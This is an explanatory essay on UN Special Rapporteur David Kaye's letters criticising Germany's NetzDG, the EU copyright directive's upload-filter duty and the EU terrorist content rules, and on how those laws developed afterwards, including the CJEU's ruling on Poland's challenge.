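# David Kaye's UN letters on NetzDG, EU upload filters and UK online harms

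## What a UN Special Rapporteur's letter is and what test it applies

David Kaye, an American law professor, was the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression from August 2014 to July 2020. During those years European governments began to draft laws that made social networks and video sites answerable for what their users post. Kaye wrote to the German government in June 2017 about its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), and to the European Commission in June 2018 about a draft copyright directive. In December 2018 he and two other rapporteurs wrote to the European Union about a proposed regulation on terrorist content. Kaye worried throughout these letters that companies facing penalties would take down lawful speech, often with software, before any judge had looked at it. Britain was working on an "online harms" law in the same period. Kaye's successor, Irene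 Khan, sent a formal UN letter about the resulting bill in March 2022.

### The office and its letters

A Special Rapporteur is an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, appoints to report on one right or theme. The UN pays rapporteurs no salary, though its human rights office provides some staff. Rapporteurs visit countries, write reports and send official letters, which the UN calls communications. Freedex, the website of Kaye's mandate, lists three kinds: allegation letters, urgent appeals and "other letters". The first two usually concern particular people, such as a jailed journalist. Other letters typically comment on laws and policies. Their reference numbers begin with OL, followed by three letters for the addressee, such as DEU for Germany, GBR for the United Kingdom and OTH for a recipient that is not a state.

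The information behind a letter usually comes from campaign groups or victims, according to the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which trains activists to use the UN system. In a guide, ISHR (2026) advises people who complain about a law to send its full text and an assessment of how it falls short of international standards. It also warns that the rapporteurs' teams are small and do not act on everything they receive.

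The letter that the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression (2018) sent to the European Commission is a good example of how these letters are structured. Kaye began with "information received", a summary of the bill's history and main articles. He then spent about four of the nine pages on the legal standards before setting out his concerns, each under its own heading. He closed by asking for a reply within 60 days and saying that the letter and any reply would be posted on a public website.

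The UN ordinarily keeps a letter confidential until the deadline for a reply has passed. According to ISHR, that deadline is usually 60 days, or 48 hours if the letter concerns a draft law. But Kaye's office published its comments on legislation as soon as it had sent them. Prompt publication mattered when he wrote to the Commission on 13 June 2018, because a committee of the European Parliament was due to vote on the bill a week later, and a letter kept private for 60 days would have become public only after the vote.

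Recipients don't have to obey such a letter or answer it. By Freedex's count, states had replied to about 52% of the mandate's communications. The UN describes a communication as implying no value judgment, in text that the Dalit rights network IDSN reproduces on its page *Submit a complaint*. That description fits a letter asking a government what happened to a prisoner better than it fits a letter on a bill, in which the rapporteur gives an opinion on the text. Kaye, for example, told the Commission that he was "very seriously concerned".

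Any influence the letters have comes mostly from other people using them. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) published an appeal in which a group of organisations and individuals cited the December 2018 letter and urged members of the European Parliament to oppose the terrorist content regulation. In the Save Online Speech Coalition's *Concerning developments for human rights online in the UK* (2022), British campaigners wrote to Khan, quoting her letter's criticism of the Online Safety Bill and asking for further help.

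### The three-part test

All these letters apply Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a treaty that 170 states had ratified by 2018. The article gives absolute protection to the right to hold opinions. It also protects the right to seek, receive and impart information of all kinds, but a state may limit this right if the limit passes three tests. Kaye (2018) explained these tests in *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, and again in his letter to the Commission, drawing largely on comments by the Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the treaty.

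The limit must first be "provided by law". This means that the public must be able to read the rule, and its wording must be precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A rule fails this test if it leaves officials free to decide case by case what is forbidden.

The restriction must also aim to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. No other aim counts, so a government cannot restrict speech merely because it dislikes criticism.

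Last, the limit must be necessary and proportionate. The state bears the burden of showing that the measure protects the interest at stake, or probably will, and that it is "the least intrusive instrument" among those that might work. That phrase comes from the Committee's comment on freedom of movement. A limit that fails any one of the three conditions is unlawful. The conditions apply even to laws against incitement to hatred, which Article 20 of the same treaty obliges states to pass.

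In a hypothetical country, a law fines any website €50,000 for leaving an "insulting" post online more than 24 hours after a complaint. A resident writes on a small town's forum that the mayor is a clown who cannot add up, and the mayor complains.

Parliament passed and published the law openly, but neither the resident nor the forum's owner can know in advance whether "clown" counts as "insulting", so the law probably fails this part of the test. The aim is easier to defend, because the reputation of others is on the list. Necessity is the hardest part for the government to show. The mayor could post a reply or sue the author. The forum could pass the complaint on to the author and leave the two of them to settle the dispute, a procedure called notice-and-notice. A court could order removal after hearing both sides. The government would have to show why none of these is enough before it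 could justify fining a third party who wrote nothing. Replacing "insulting" with "false statements of fact that seriously damage a person's reputation" would make the rule clearer but would not make the fine easier to justify as necessary, because the forum would still have to judge truth and damage within a day, under threat of a fine.

### Who answers for a post

Whether the forum's owner in that example is legally responsible for what users post is a question of intermediary liability, and countries have answered it very differently. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most civil claims over users' posts. Brazil's rules, as Kaye described them in 2018, required a court order before a platform had to restrict particular content. The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 took a middle course. Under Poland's version, summarised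 in the UN Human Rights Council's *Overview of Submissions Received in Preparation of A/HRC/38/35* (2018), a platform was exempt as long as it did not know that a post was unlawful and, once it learned, removed the post without undue delay. The directive also barred member states from imposing general monitoring, which means requiring platforms to check everything users post.

Under the European model, a platform normally reviewed a post after it was public and someone had complained about it. An upload filter checks every file as the user submits it, and can block the file before anyone sees it if the software finds a match or predicts a violation. One common technique is hash matching, in which the software computes a digital fingerprint of a file and compares it with the fingerprints of known forbidden files. Kaye accepted that automation could help companies deal with huge volumes of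 material, and noted that they widely use hash matching to find images of child sexual abuse. Those images are illegal wherever they appear. A clip from a terrorist group's video is harder to judge, because a recruiter and a news programme might upload the same footage, and the fingerprint doesn't show why it was uploaded.

Mistakes happen under both systems. Other people may have read a post before it was wrongly removed after a complaint, and they can ask about it, but when a filter blocks a post at upload, the author may be the only person who knows it existed.

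Whether a platform removes too much or too little depends on who pays for its mistakes. Suppose the forum's owner receives 100 complaints in a year. A court would find ten of the posts unlawful, but the owner cannot tell which ten. Each deletion costs the forum about €5 in lost readers and annoyed members. If the owner leaves everything up and the state fines every violation at €50,000, the fines total €500,000. Deleting all 100 posts costs €500, but 90 of them were lawful. Hiring a lawyer to review each complaint for €100 would cost €10,000, twenty times as much as deleting every post. On these figures, deleting a post is cheaper than risking the fine whenever the chance that it is illegal exceeds one in 10,000.

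This gives platforms a reason to remove too much, even without ill will. Kaye wrote more cautiously that such rules put so much pressure on companies that they "may remove lawful content in a broad effort to avoid liability". He also noted that, outside copyright, very few companies in 2018 let users contest complaints against their posts, and that weak appeals favoured complainants over the users who had posted. Global Partners Digital, which sent Kaye evidence for his report, thought strict liability was the most likely to produce overly broad restrictions, but added that conditional rules like Europe's could have a similar effect.

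The argument gives a reason to expect that platforms will remove lawful speech, but little basis for estimating how much. My forum figures would be quite different if the law punished only repeated failures, or if users could claim damages for wrongful deletions. Large platforms also have commercial reasons to keep popular material online. Only evidence from a law's operation can show how much lawful speech it removes.

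### The April 2018 report

Kaye set out his general position in a report to the Human Rights Council dated 6 April 2018 (A/HRC/38/35). He had taken written evidence from governments and campaign groups and visited the headquarters of Facebook, Github, Google, Reddit and Twitter. The report came ten months after his letter to Germany and two months before his letter to the Commission, which quotes the report.

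In paragraph 32, Kaye wrote that tools that scan music and video for copyright infringement at upload had already raised concerns about overblocking. Extending them to terrorism and other subjects, he wrote, threatened to create "comprehensive and disproportionate regimes of pre-publication censorship". He gave the technical reason in paragraph 33, which is that software has difficulty with context. In paragraph 67 he recommended that states and intergovernmental organisations not adopt laws or arrangements that require "proactive" monitoring or filtering, because such duties conflict with the right to privacy and probably amount to censorship before publication.

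Kaye wanted states to make companies disclose how they moderate and offer remedies to users whose posts they wrongly remove. In the most demanding part of the report, he also wanted states to restrict content only through an order from an independent court. The e-commerce directive had for years encouraged European platforms to act on complaints with no court involved, so the existing system was already hard to reconcile with his standard. An obvious objection is that no court could rule on every complaint a large network receives. In his letter to the Commission, Kaye pointed to notice-and-notice and faster court procedures as milder alternatives, but neither seems likely to deal with a video that is spreading quickly.

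Like the letters, the report does not bind states. Article 19 does not mention filters, but Kaye interprets its necessity test as ruling out a legal duty to use them. A government could dispute that conclusion even if it accepted the test.

### Letters to Brussels

Germany has ratified the ICCPR, so Kaye could tell its government directly what the treaty required. The treaty is open to states, and the European Union is not a party, although all its member states are. Rapporteurs therefore cannot accuse the Commission of breaching it, but they may still write to the Union. The UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty's *Submission of information to the special procedures* explains that communications can also go to intergovernmental organisations.

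Kaye reminded the Commission of the obligations that bind "all member States" and addressed his final appeal to their governments as well. Ministers from those governments vote on EU laws in the Council, and the governments must then write directives into national law or enforce regulations at home. They remain answerable under the ICCPR when they do. The EU institutions are separately bound by the Union's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also protects freedom of expression and requires limits on it to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Anyone asking the EU's Court of Justice to strike down a filtering duty would have to argue from the Charter, though much of Kaye's reasoning would still apply.

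The letters reached lawmakers at different stages. Kaye wrote after the German Cabinet had approved its bill, according to ITI Germany's *Germany receives letter from UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression*. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), a note dated 3 December, put forward a "general approach", the governments' common negotiating position, four days before the joint letter of 7 December 2018. That letter became public on 11 December, according to EDRi's *Terrorist Content Regulation* (2018).

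| Date | Reference | Addressee | Law | Stage of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | OL DEU 1/2017 | German government | Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) | Approved by Cabinet, awaiting a vote in parliament |
| 13 June 2018 | OL OTH 41/2018 | European Commission | Copyright directive, Article 13 | Council position adopted 25 May; Parliament committee vote due 20 or 21 June |
| 7 December 2018 (joint letter) | OL OTH 71/2018 | European Union | Terrorist content regulation | Council general approach tabled 3 December; Parliament still to decide |
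| March 2022 (Irene Khan) | OL GBR 5/2022 | UK government | Online Safety Bill | Proposed bill, not yet law |

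## Germany's Network Enforcement Act: the letter of June 2017 and what followed

### The bill and the reasons for it

Germany took in about a million refugees around 2015, and abuse of refugees and of politicians who had welcomed them spread on social media. Justice minister Heiko Maas brought Facebook, Google and Twitter into a task force, where the companies agreed to remove most illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint. Maas then had Jugendschutz.net, which monitors compliance with youth protection law, test the platforms by reporting about 200 illegal posts to each (Echikson and Knodt, *Germany's NetzDG*, 2018). YouTube deleted 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. Within the promised 24 hours, the rates were 82%, 31% and zero.

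These figures became Maas's main argument for a law, although his opponents disputed the method. The companies had done better in other tests. A Council of Europe study cites a European Commission exercise in which companies removed 70% of reported hate speech within 24 hours. In the German part of the Commission's tests, the removal rate rose from 52% in December 2016 to 100% a year later, though the last round covered only a little over 200 items. Accredited organisations had submitted those German reports, whereas the justice ministry had complained that companies ignored ordinary users. The platforms may have paid more attention to reports from organisations they knew.

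Maas presented a first draft on 14 March 2017. The Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's *Draft Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), the version of 27 March, applied to profit-making networks with at least two million users in Germany. The ministry thought at most ten companies would qualify. The draft covered only posts that broke one of 24 listed sections of the Criminal Code.

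Once a user complained, the network had to check the post. If the post was "manifestly unlawful", meaning that it was clearly criminal without close examination, the network had 24 hours to delete or block it. For other unlawful posts it had seven days, during which it could ask the author for comments or consult outside lawyers. The ministry presented the longer period as a safeguard against deletion under time pressure. The network also had to give the complainant and the author reasons for its decision, keep a deleted post as evidence for ten weeks, and remove any copies elsewhere on the platform.

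Individuals could be fined up to €5 million and companies up to €50 million for failing to run a proper complaints system, so a network would not normally be fined for misjudging one post. An earlier draft had allowed a fine after a single incident, but the ministry removed that line before the Cabinet approved the bill on 5 April, according to Reuters' *Germany Gives Social Media Companies a Break Over Hate Speech* (2017).

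### Kaye's seven concerns

Kaye sent letter OL DEU 1/2017 on 1 June 2017. He accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in acting against terrorism, child pornography and incitement to hatred, but objected to the role the bill gave private companies. ITI Germany counts seven concerns in the letter. Kaye also made two errors that do not affect his argument. He called the bill the "Netzdurchführungsgesetz" instead of the Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, and he gave the date of Maas's first draft as the date of the Cabinet's proposal.

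Kaye's first objection was that the offences were vague. He wrote that a ban resting on criteria such as "insult" or "defamation" was incompatible with Article 19 of the ICCPR. Section 185 of the Criminal Code sets a penalty for insult without defining the word, and German courts have worked out its meaning case by case. A moderator with a day to decide will find that case law much harder to use than a judge would. Kaye also thought the bill's list of offences too broad, because it put offences as different as child pornography, reviling a religion and forging data under the same procedure. But if "insult" is too vague for a platform to apply, it is hard to see how the Criminal Code itself could pass the same test, and the government was unlikely to concede that it failed in a letter about social networks.

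Kaye also said that platforms were in no position to assess context. German law, for example, bans the symbols of unconstitutional organisations but makes exceptions for teaching, art and research, so whether posting a photograph of a swastika is a crime can depend on its purpose.

Third, Kaye found the definition of "social network" unclear. He read the bill's wording as covering messaging services and its explanatory notes as excluding them. The notes to the March draft had included messengers with large group chats, so he was probably working from a later version. The digital rights network EDRi (2017) raised the same problem on 20 June.

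Kaye's fourth concern, the one people usually remember, was that high fines and deadlines of 24 hours and seven days could lead networks to delete legitimate posts "as a precaution to avoid penalties". He called this "pre-cautionary censorship". In raising it, he did not discuss the rule that networks would be fined for a defective system and not for a single wrong decision. That rule considerably weakens the incentive to over-remove.

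Kaye's fifth concern was the lack of judicial oversight. He wrote that making companies liable for not removing other people's posts without a court's involvement was "not compatible with international human rights law". Under the bill, the Federal Office of Justice, which imposed the fines, had to get a court to rule that a post was unlawful before it could fine a network for leaving it up. But a network could delete a post without a ruling, and it risked no fine under the bill if the post was lawful. An author who objected would have had to sue. The free-speech organisation Article 19 (2017) made a similar criticism of the final law, writing that the courts' limited role "does nothing to address over-blocking".

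Kaye's last two concerns were about privacy. The bill required networks to document every complaint and their response, with no stated limit on how long they kept the records. Kaye feared that this would make it easier for the state to identify people who had posted or merely read forbidden material. The bill also widened a clause that let services give a user's details to someone enforcing intellectual property rights. It added "other absolutely protected rights", so a person who felt defamed could seek the name behind an anonymous account. Kaye objected that no court would have to approve the disclosure.

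He closed by asking the government for a "comprehensive review" of the bill. EDRi went further and recommended abandoning it.

### Copies and filters

Kaye does not mention filters or automated tools in any of the seven concerns, nor does he address the duty to remove copies. His explicit warnings about filtering came in 2018. Reading this letter as a warning about upload filters is therefore an inference, which can be drawn in two ways.

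The bill's deadlines and fines gave networks that had to judge a great many complaints quickly a reason to use software to sort some of them. The ministry estimated that networks received at least 500,000 complaints a year from Germany. According to the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, civil society groups and industry bodies feared at the time that leaving decisions about legality to companies would encourage automated filters. But software that sorts complaints is not an upload filter. Under the bill, a network's duties began with a complaint, so it could comply by hiring more moderators, without checking any posts at upload.

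The duty to remove copies leads to filters more directly. To find every copy of a deleted video, a network has to compare that video with everything else it stores, most likely by hash matching. If it must also keep new copies off, it has to check each upload. The text of 27 March mentioned only copies already "located on the platform", but critics understood the duty to include re-uploads. A coalition of rights groups and technology companies objected to the duty in EDRi's *Germany's Draft Network Enforcement Law is a threat to freedom of expression* (2017), a letter to the Commission dated 22 May.

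The dispute then centred on the EU's ban on general monitoring. The ministry said the bill imposed no general duty to search for illegal material. Jugendschutz.net argued that looking for one known item was a specific task, which the e-commerce directive allowed. That is a fair reading of the directive's preamble, but a network can't find a known video without scanning files from users who have done nothing wrong.

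Lawmakers dropped the duty before the vote, so under the final law somebody had to report each new copy. Echikson and Knodt regretted the change. The Counter Extremism Project, which campaigns against extremist material online, supported their research, and they cite its finding that 91% of the Islamic State videos it examined on YouTube had been uploaded more than once and that 24% stayed online for over two hours.

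### The vote and the government's answer

The Bundestag passed the law on 30 June 2017 (Reuters, *German parliament votes to fine social media over hate speech*, 2017), 29 days after Kaye wrote. Germany replied to him on 9 August, according to ITI Germany. This was after the 60 days he had asked for and almost six weeks after the vote, too late for the reply to shape the law. Human Rights Watch, in an article republished by Hiiraan Online (2018), reported that the government defended the law by pointing to changes to the draft Kaye had reviewed, including greater flexibility.

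The government had already set out its case more fully that spring in its *Response of the German authorities to an alert dated 28 April 2017*, which answered a press-freedom alert at the Council of Europe. It argued that the bill created no new duty to remove or filter content, since European law already required platforms to act once they knew of illegal material. The bill covered only crimes, which the German constitution does not protect as free expression. In reply to the fear that networks would delete content whenever in doubt, the government said that only culpable, systemic failures would lead to fines and that a court would settle doubtful cases before any fine was imposed.

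The last two points do answer the charge that a network would face ruin over one wrong guess. But the claim that criminal content enjoys no protection doesn't address Kaye's objection, which was about lawful posts that a company mistakes for criminal ones. The government's argument works only if companies can tell the difference.

Two English translations of the adopted law, the Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017) and *Act improving law enforcement on social networks* (2017), show what lawmakers changed. The table compares the adopted law with Kaye's concerns.

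| Kaye's concern | In the adopted law |
|---|---|
| Vague and broad offences | Insult and defamation stay; three sections on disparaging the president, the state and its organs go |
| Judgments that depend on context | Networks still decide, but may refer hard cases to a recognised self-regulation body |
| Unclear definition of a network | Platforms for individual communication are outside the law |
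| High fines and short deadlines | The 24-hour deadline and €50 million maximum stay; networks may take longer than seven days over unclear cases |
| No judicial oversight | No court ruling before removal; still one before a fine over a post left up |
| Stored user data | Duty to keep records stays, but no longer ties complaint records to Germany |
| Disclosure of identities without a court | A court must first approve the disclosure |

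The final law gave Kaye most of what he wanted on messaging services and disclosure. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2017) confirmed in July that it did not cover e-mail and messenger services. The central question was who decides whether a post is illegal. Lawmakers left that decision to private parties, but gave networks more time and the option of outside help.

There is no good basis for crediting the letter with these changes. EDRi noted at the time that industry, academics and the Bundestag's legal service had also raised serious concerns, and several had done so before Kaye. The removal of the single-incident line, which did most to soften the fines, came two months before he wrote. His letter may have added some weight to objections that lawmakers had already heard, but nothing in the sequence of events shows that it did.

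### Did networks delete too much?

The law took full effect on 1 January 2018. In the first six months, Facebook removed 21.2% of the posts reported under the law and Twitter removed 10.8%, according to Echikson and Knodt, who used the companies' own reports. They concluded that the law had not led platforms to adopt a policy of "take down, ask later".

These figures count against the crudest version of the over-removal argument because the big networks, unlike the imaginary forum in the previous section, rejected most complaints. The ministry had forecast about 500 penalty proceedings a year over complaint handling, but the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for poor reporting. The office found that Facebook's report for the first half of 2018 did not reflect the actual number of complaints, according to *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech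 law* (2019). Facebook's 21.2% figure comes from the same report, so it calls for some caution.

A removal rate also cannot show whether the removed posts were lawful. Suppose users report 100 posts, ten of them are illegal, and the network deletes 21. At least 11 of the deleted posts were lawful, even though the network rejected 79 complaints. To measure over-removal, someone with legal training would have to read the deleted posts, but the companies' reports give only totals.

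The reports also leave out the much larger number of posts that Facebook deleted under its own community standards. Echikson and Knodt found that Facebook made its NetzDG complaint form hard to fill in and preferred to remove posts under those standards, which carried no risk of a fine under the law. If fear of the law led Facebook to enforce its standards more strictly, it could have removed lawful posts that never appeared in the NetzDG statistics. But Facebook also had commercial reasons to enforce its standards, and the totals do not separate the two motives.

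The government's evaluation of September 2020 also could not judge the quality of the platforms' decisions because the data did not exist, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*. In an expert opinion for a public hearing, the Hamburg media research institute Leibniz-HBI considered the incentive to over-block a serious constitutional problem, but held that research allowed no reliable statements on important questions about the law's effects. Kaye had said that the law "may" or "could" lead companies to remove lawful speech. The first years of NetzDG neither confirmed that nor ruled it out, partly because the numbers lawmakers had asked companies to publish could not settle the question.

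### The case for the law

Maas defended the law as a protection for free speech. In remarks quoted in Eurozine's *No freedom to hate* (2017), he argued that online threats and defamation were silencing people and so taking away their freedom to speak. A count of deleted posts misses this loss, because threats can drive people off a platform without any of their posts being deleted.

There is some evidence that the law reduced hatred. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2023) linked NetzDG to a 4% fall in the toxicity of tweets about refugees by far-right users. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a law with the change in a less affected group over the same period. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, the difference between those changes is the law's effect.

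Jiménez Durán and colleagues also looked at violence and other offline crimes. In a later version of their paper, they report that anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure (a measure of how far values spread around their average). The effect is small, but a law aimed at online posts could easily have had no effect on offline crime. Use of the moderated platforms went up, which fits Maas's argument better than the fear that heavy moderation would drive people away.

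This evidence doesn't settle whether NetzDG led networks to delete legal speech, as Kaye feared. Toxicity measures how hostile a text is, and plenty of hostile speech is legal. Tweets would become milder whether networks deleted only crimes or also deleted a good deal of lawful anger. Two of the economists, Müller and Schwarz, accept part of this point. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), they favour moderation based on existing law, as NetzDG was, but warn that removing posts may distort debate and that the rules must be clear and narrow. Kaye's first objection was that "insult" is neither clear nor narrow.

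### From NetzDG to the Digital Services Act

The German government (2020) proposed amending the law. It judged that complaint handling had generally worked but that some provisions needed refining, such as those on how easily users could find and use the reporting forms. The amendment parliament passed in 2021 also addressed part of the imbalance in the original law by letting users require a network to review its decision to delete a post, and letting complainants do the same when it left one up.

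The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, sets common rules for platforms in all member states. Germany's law implementing the act took effect in May 2024 and repealed most of NetzDG, including the 24-hour and seven-day deadlines. Social networks must still name someone in Germany who can receive court papers.

The EU act has no fixed deadline for ordinary complaints. Platforms must decide on them in a timely and careful way, give reasons when they restrict a post, and let its author contest the decision, first with the company and then before an independent dispute body. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, potentially much more than under the German law. Platforms still make the first decision on most posts without a court, so Kaye's objection about judicial oversight also applies to the new law.

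## Article 13 of the EU copyright directive: the letter of June 2018 and what followed

### A duty to keep works off the platform

NetzDG let networks wait for complaints before acting. Article 13 of the copyright directive that the EU was drafting in the same years was stricter, because it made platforms responsible for keeping certain works from appearing at all.

The European Commission proposed the directive in September 2016. Users were uploading huge numbers of songs and film clips to video sites, and the sites could rely on the exemption in the e-commerce directive. The Commission's *Reply to Open Letter* (2018), sent to EDRi in February, justified changing this on the grounds that copyright holders were finding it harder to decide how such sites used their works and to negotiate terms.

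The member states agreed on their own version of the directive in the Council on 25 May 2018, with Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Belgium and Hungary voting against. Under this text, a site that hosted users' uploads was communicating those works to the public, so it needed the rightsholders' permission. A licence would also cover users who uploaded the works without a commercial purpose. But rightsholders could refuse to grant one, and no site could sign a contract with every photographer and songwriter in Europe.

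For unlicensed works, the site lost the protection of the e-commerce directive. It could escape liability only by showing that it had made "best efforts", through "effective and proportionate measures", to keep out works that rightsholders had identified to it. It also had to remove a work quickly once a rightsholder reported it, and make best efforts to stop anyone from uploading it again. The blog post *Coreper agrees common position on text of draft DSM Directive* (2018) explains that the standard was that of a "diligent operator", so a site would not be liable for every work that got through despite reasonable precautions.

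The Commission's 2016 draft gave "effective content recognition technologies" as an example of a suitable measure. The Council removed that phrase, and its version of the article doesn't mention filters, but it kept the result that the technology was supposed to deliver. If a record company sends a site 10,000 songs it wants kept off, the site has to compare every new upload with those songs before the public can hear it. Staff could do that for a dozen uploads a day, but a site with thousands an hour needs software.

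The Commission told EDRi that the article did not require sites to use any specific monitoring measure and did not impose general monitoring. Giovanni Buttarelli, the EU's data protection supervisor, agreed that the article did not impose general monitoring, according to *Data protection expert details concerns over Copyright Directive* (2018), a notice from the British copyright research centre CREATe. But he worried that the unclear wording might create a "paradoxical, even quixotic" obligation that nobody could carry out in practice.

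### Kaye's objections

In letter OL OTH 41/2018, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression (2018) focused on this indirect pressure to filter. Kaye acknowledged that the latest drafts did not mention upload filters, but he thought the duties were so vague that cautious sites would install filters anyway. The vagueness also made the draft hard to reconcile with the "provided by law" condition. The draft listed factors for judging a site's efforts, such as its size and the cost of the technology, but Kaye found that these still left "considerable leeway for interpretation".

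Kaye misread the Council's text as letting a site either keep identified works out or remove them quickly after a notice. The text joined the two conditions with "and", so a site had to meet both, and the pressure to filter was stronger than his summary suggests.

Kaye objected in principle to filters blocking uploads before any judge had considered whether the block was lawful and necessary. He added that filters could not handle the exceptions to copyright, which let people use parts of others' works for purposes such as criticism, satire, parody, reporting and teaching.

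The Council proposed to handle wrongful blocks through a complaints procedure that each site would run with rightsholders. Kaye doubted that this would give users the "effective remedy" that the ICCPR requires. He did not consider the sites independent enough to rule on users' rights, because most of them act in their shareholders' interests. A site could also claim that an upload had broken its own terms of service, and the user might then lose access to the complaints procedure, which applied to blocks under the directive. That worry was plausible, given that Facebook preferred to remove posts under its own standards when NetzDG left it the choice. A user who wins a complaint also usually gets only the upload back, which is little use if the post was about an event that has passed, such as an election debate.

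Kaye expected nonprofits and small sites to suffer most. They could rarely afford licences from media companies, so they would face the duty to monitor instead. The draft excluded some nonprofits, such as online encyclopaedias, but did not clearly exempt nonprofits in general. He warned that the burden would stop small sites from growing and strengthen the companies that already dominated the market.

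He tied this last point to Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR), which protects everyone's right to take part in cultural life and to benefit from science. The article also protects authors' "moral and material interests", so rightsholders can invoke it too. Kaye argued that the two protections should work together, with exceptions that leave room for new creative work.

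Kaye took his milder alternatives, notice-and-notice and faster court procedures, from the Manila Principles, guidelines on intermediary liability that civil society groups and academics drew up in 2015. Forwarding a complaint to the uploader might settle a dispute about a parody, but it would do little about someone who uploads a whole film under a false name and ignores the message. A faster court procedure would deal better with a single case of that kind, but not with thousands of them.

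### How a small error rate adds up

In a hypothetical example, a site receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 10,000 (1%) infringe copyright. Its filter blocks 95% of the infringing uploads and wrongly blocks 1% of the 990,000 lawful ones. That makes 9,500 infringing uploads and 9,900 lawful ones, so about 51% of the blocks are mistakes, even though the filter lets 99% of lawful uploads through.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 10% of uploads infringe, the share of blocks that are mistaken falls to about 9%. It falls by about as much if the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of lawful uploads.

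The mistakes would also fall unevenly, because a home video without music will rarely match anything. If 20,000 of the lawful uploads quoted or parodied someone else's work and all the mistaken blocks fell on them, the filter would block about half of those uploads.

Rightsholders replied that the text ruled out such mistakes. The British Copyright Council, which represents copyright owners, pointed to amended wording under which the measures "mustn't stop non-infringing content being uploaded". It also expected that platforms would have to recognise only a small amount of unlicensed material. This has some merit, because every licence makes lawful some uploads that a site would otherwise have had to block.

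The promise about lawful uploads is less convincing. Banning wrongful blocks doesn't make software better at recognising parody. It might change how strictly a site sets its filter, but only if wrongful blocks had consequences for the site. Under the Council's text, a site could be liable for letting through a pirated song, but if it blocked a parody, it faced a complaint that it would handle itself.

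Kaye had asked the Commission for a reply. When he returned to the subject in the UN's *EU must align copyright reform with international human rights standards says expert* (2019), he mentioned his letter but no answer to it. Judging by its earlier letter to EDRi, the Commission would probably have pointed to three provisions in the text Kaye had criticised: rightsholders would have to identify their works, measures had to be proportionate and users could complain.

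### From Article 13 to Article 17

A week after Kaye's letter, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee narrowly backed the key provisions. The full Parliament then refused by 318 votes to 278 to open negotiations on that basis, and adopted an amended position on 12 September by 438 to 226, according to CREATe. Kaye's letter was one of many objections in a fierce campaign, and its effect cannot be determined from the votes.

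Parliament's version required human review of complaints and gave users access to an independent body and a court. The negotiators kept these safeguards but dropped an instruction to avoid "automated blocking of content" when defining best practices. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, and Article 13 became Article 17. The table compares Kaye's concerns with the final article, *Use of protected content by online content-sharing service providers*, and with the directive's definition of the services it covers.

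| Kaye's concern | In the adopted directive |
|---|---|
| Vague duties | "Best efforts" stays, with "high industry standards of professional diligence" as the yardstick |
| Blocking before publication | Platforms must still keep identified works out, but the article must not lead to general monitoring |
| Filters that miss context | Lawful uploads must stay available; every state must allow quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche |
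| Companies judging complaints | Human review, an impartial out-of-court procedure and access to a court |
| Blocks relabelled as breaches of terms | No specific rule |
| Burden on nonprofits and small sites | Covers only services that promote uploads for profit; lighter duties for some new services |

Users gained most on remedies. The Council had wanted states only to "endeavour" to set up independent bodies, but the final text obliges them to make out-of-court procedures available. The Digital Services Act later partly filled the gap on terms of service by giving users complaint rights that also cover blocks a platform makes under its own rules.

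The lighter duties apply to services that have been available in the EU for less than three years and have a turnover below €10 million. They must try to get licences and must remove works after a notice, but they need not block works in advance. If they attract more than five million visitors a month, they must also try to prevent repeat uploads. Kaye said in March 2019 that most platforms would not qualify and would have to pay for expensive filters. A small site loses the exemption after three years, however little it earns, although regulators and courts must still consider its size when they judge its efforts.

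Kaye was also sceptical of the new protection for parody and quotation. He noted that "even the most experienced lawyers" struggled to tell infringements from exceptions, which differed between member states.

### Poland's challenge

Poland asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) in May 2019 to annul the article. It argued, much as Kaye had, that platforms had to check uploads in advance to avoid liability, that only automatic filters could do this, and that filters would block lawful speech. The Parliament and the Council denied that the article limited users' freedom of expression, and added that the legislature would not be responsible for any such limit.

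In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU agreed with Poland that the article requires platforms to review uploads in advance and, depending on the number and type of files they receive, to use automatic tools. Neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative at the hearing, as the law blog The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) also noted. The court held the EU legislature responsible for the resulting limit on expression. Kaye had been right that the duty would lead to filters even though the text did not name them.

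The judges still upheld the article. They applied the EU's Charter, not the ICCPR, and disagreed with Kaye about vagueness. They held that an open phrase such as "best efforts" can satisfy the requirement that limits on rights be provided for by law, because it lets the rule adapt as technology changes and leaves platforms free to choose how to comply.

The judges were also less demanding than Kaye on necessity. Poland had suggested that platforms should only have to seek licences and remove works after a notice. The judges accepted that this would restrict speech less, but rejected it because it would protect copyright less effectively. Kaye's notice-and-notice system would fail for the same reason, since it requires even less of platforms. His own standard, the least intrusive measure that "might achieve the desired result", leaves more room for an alternative that works somewhat less well.

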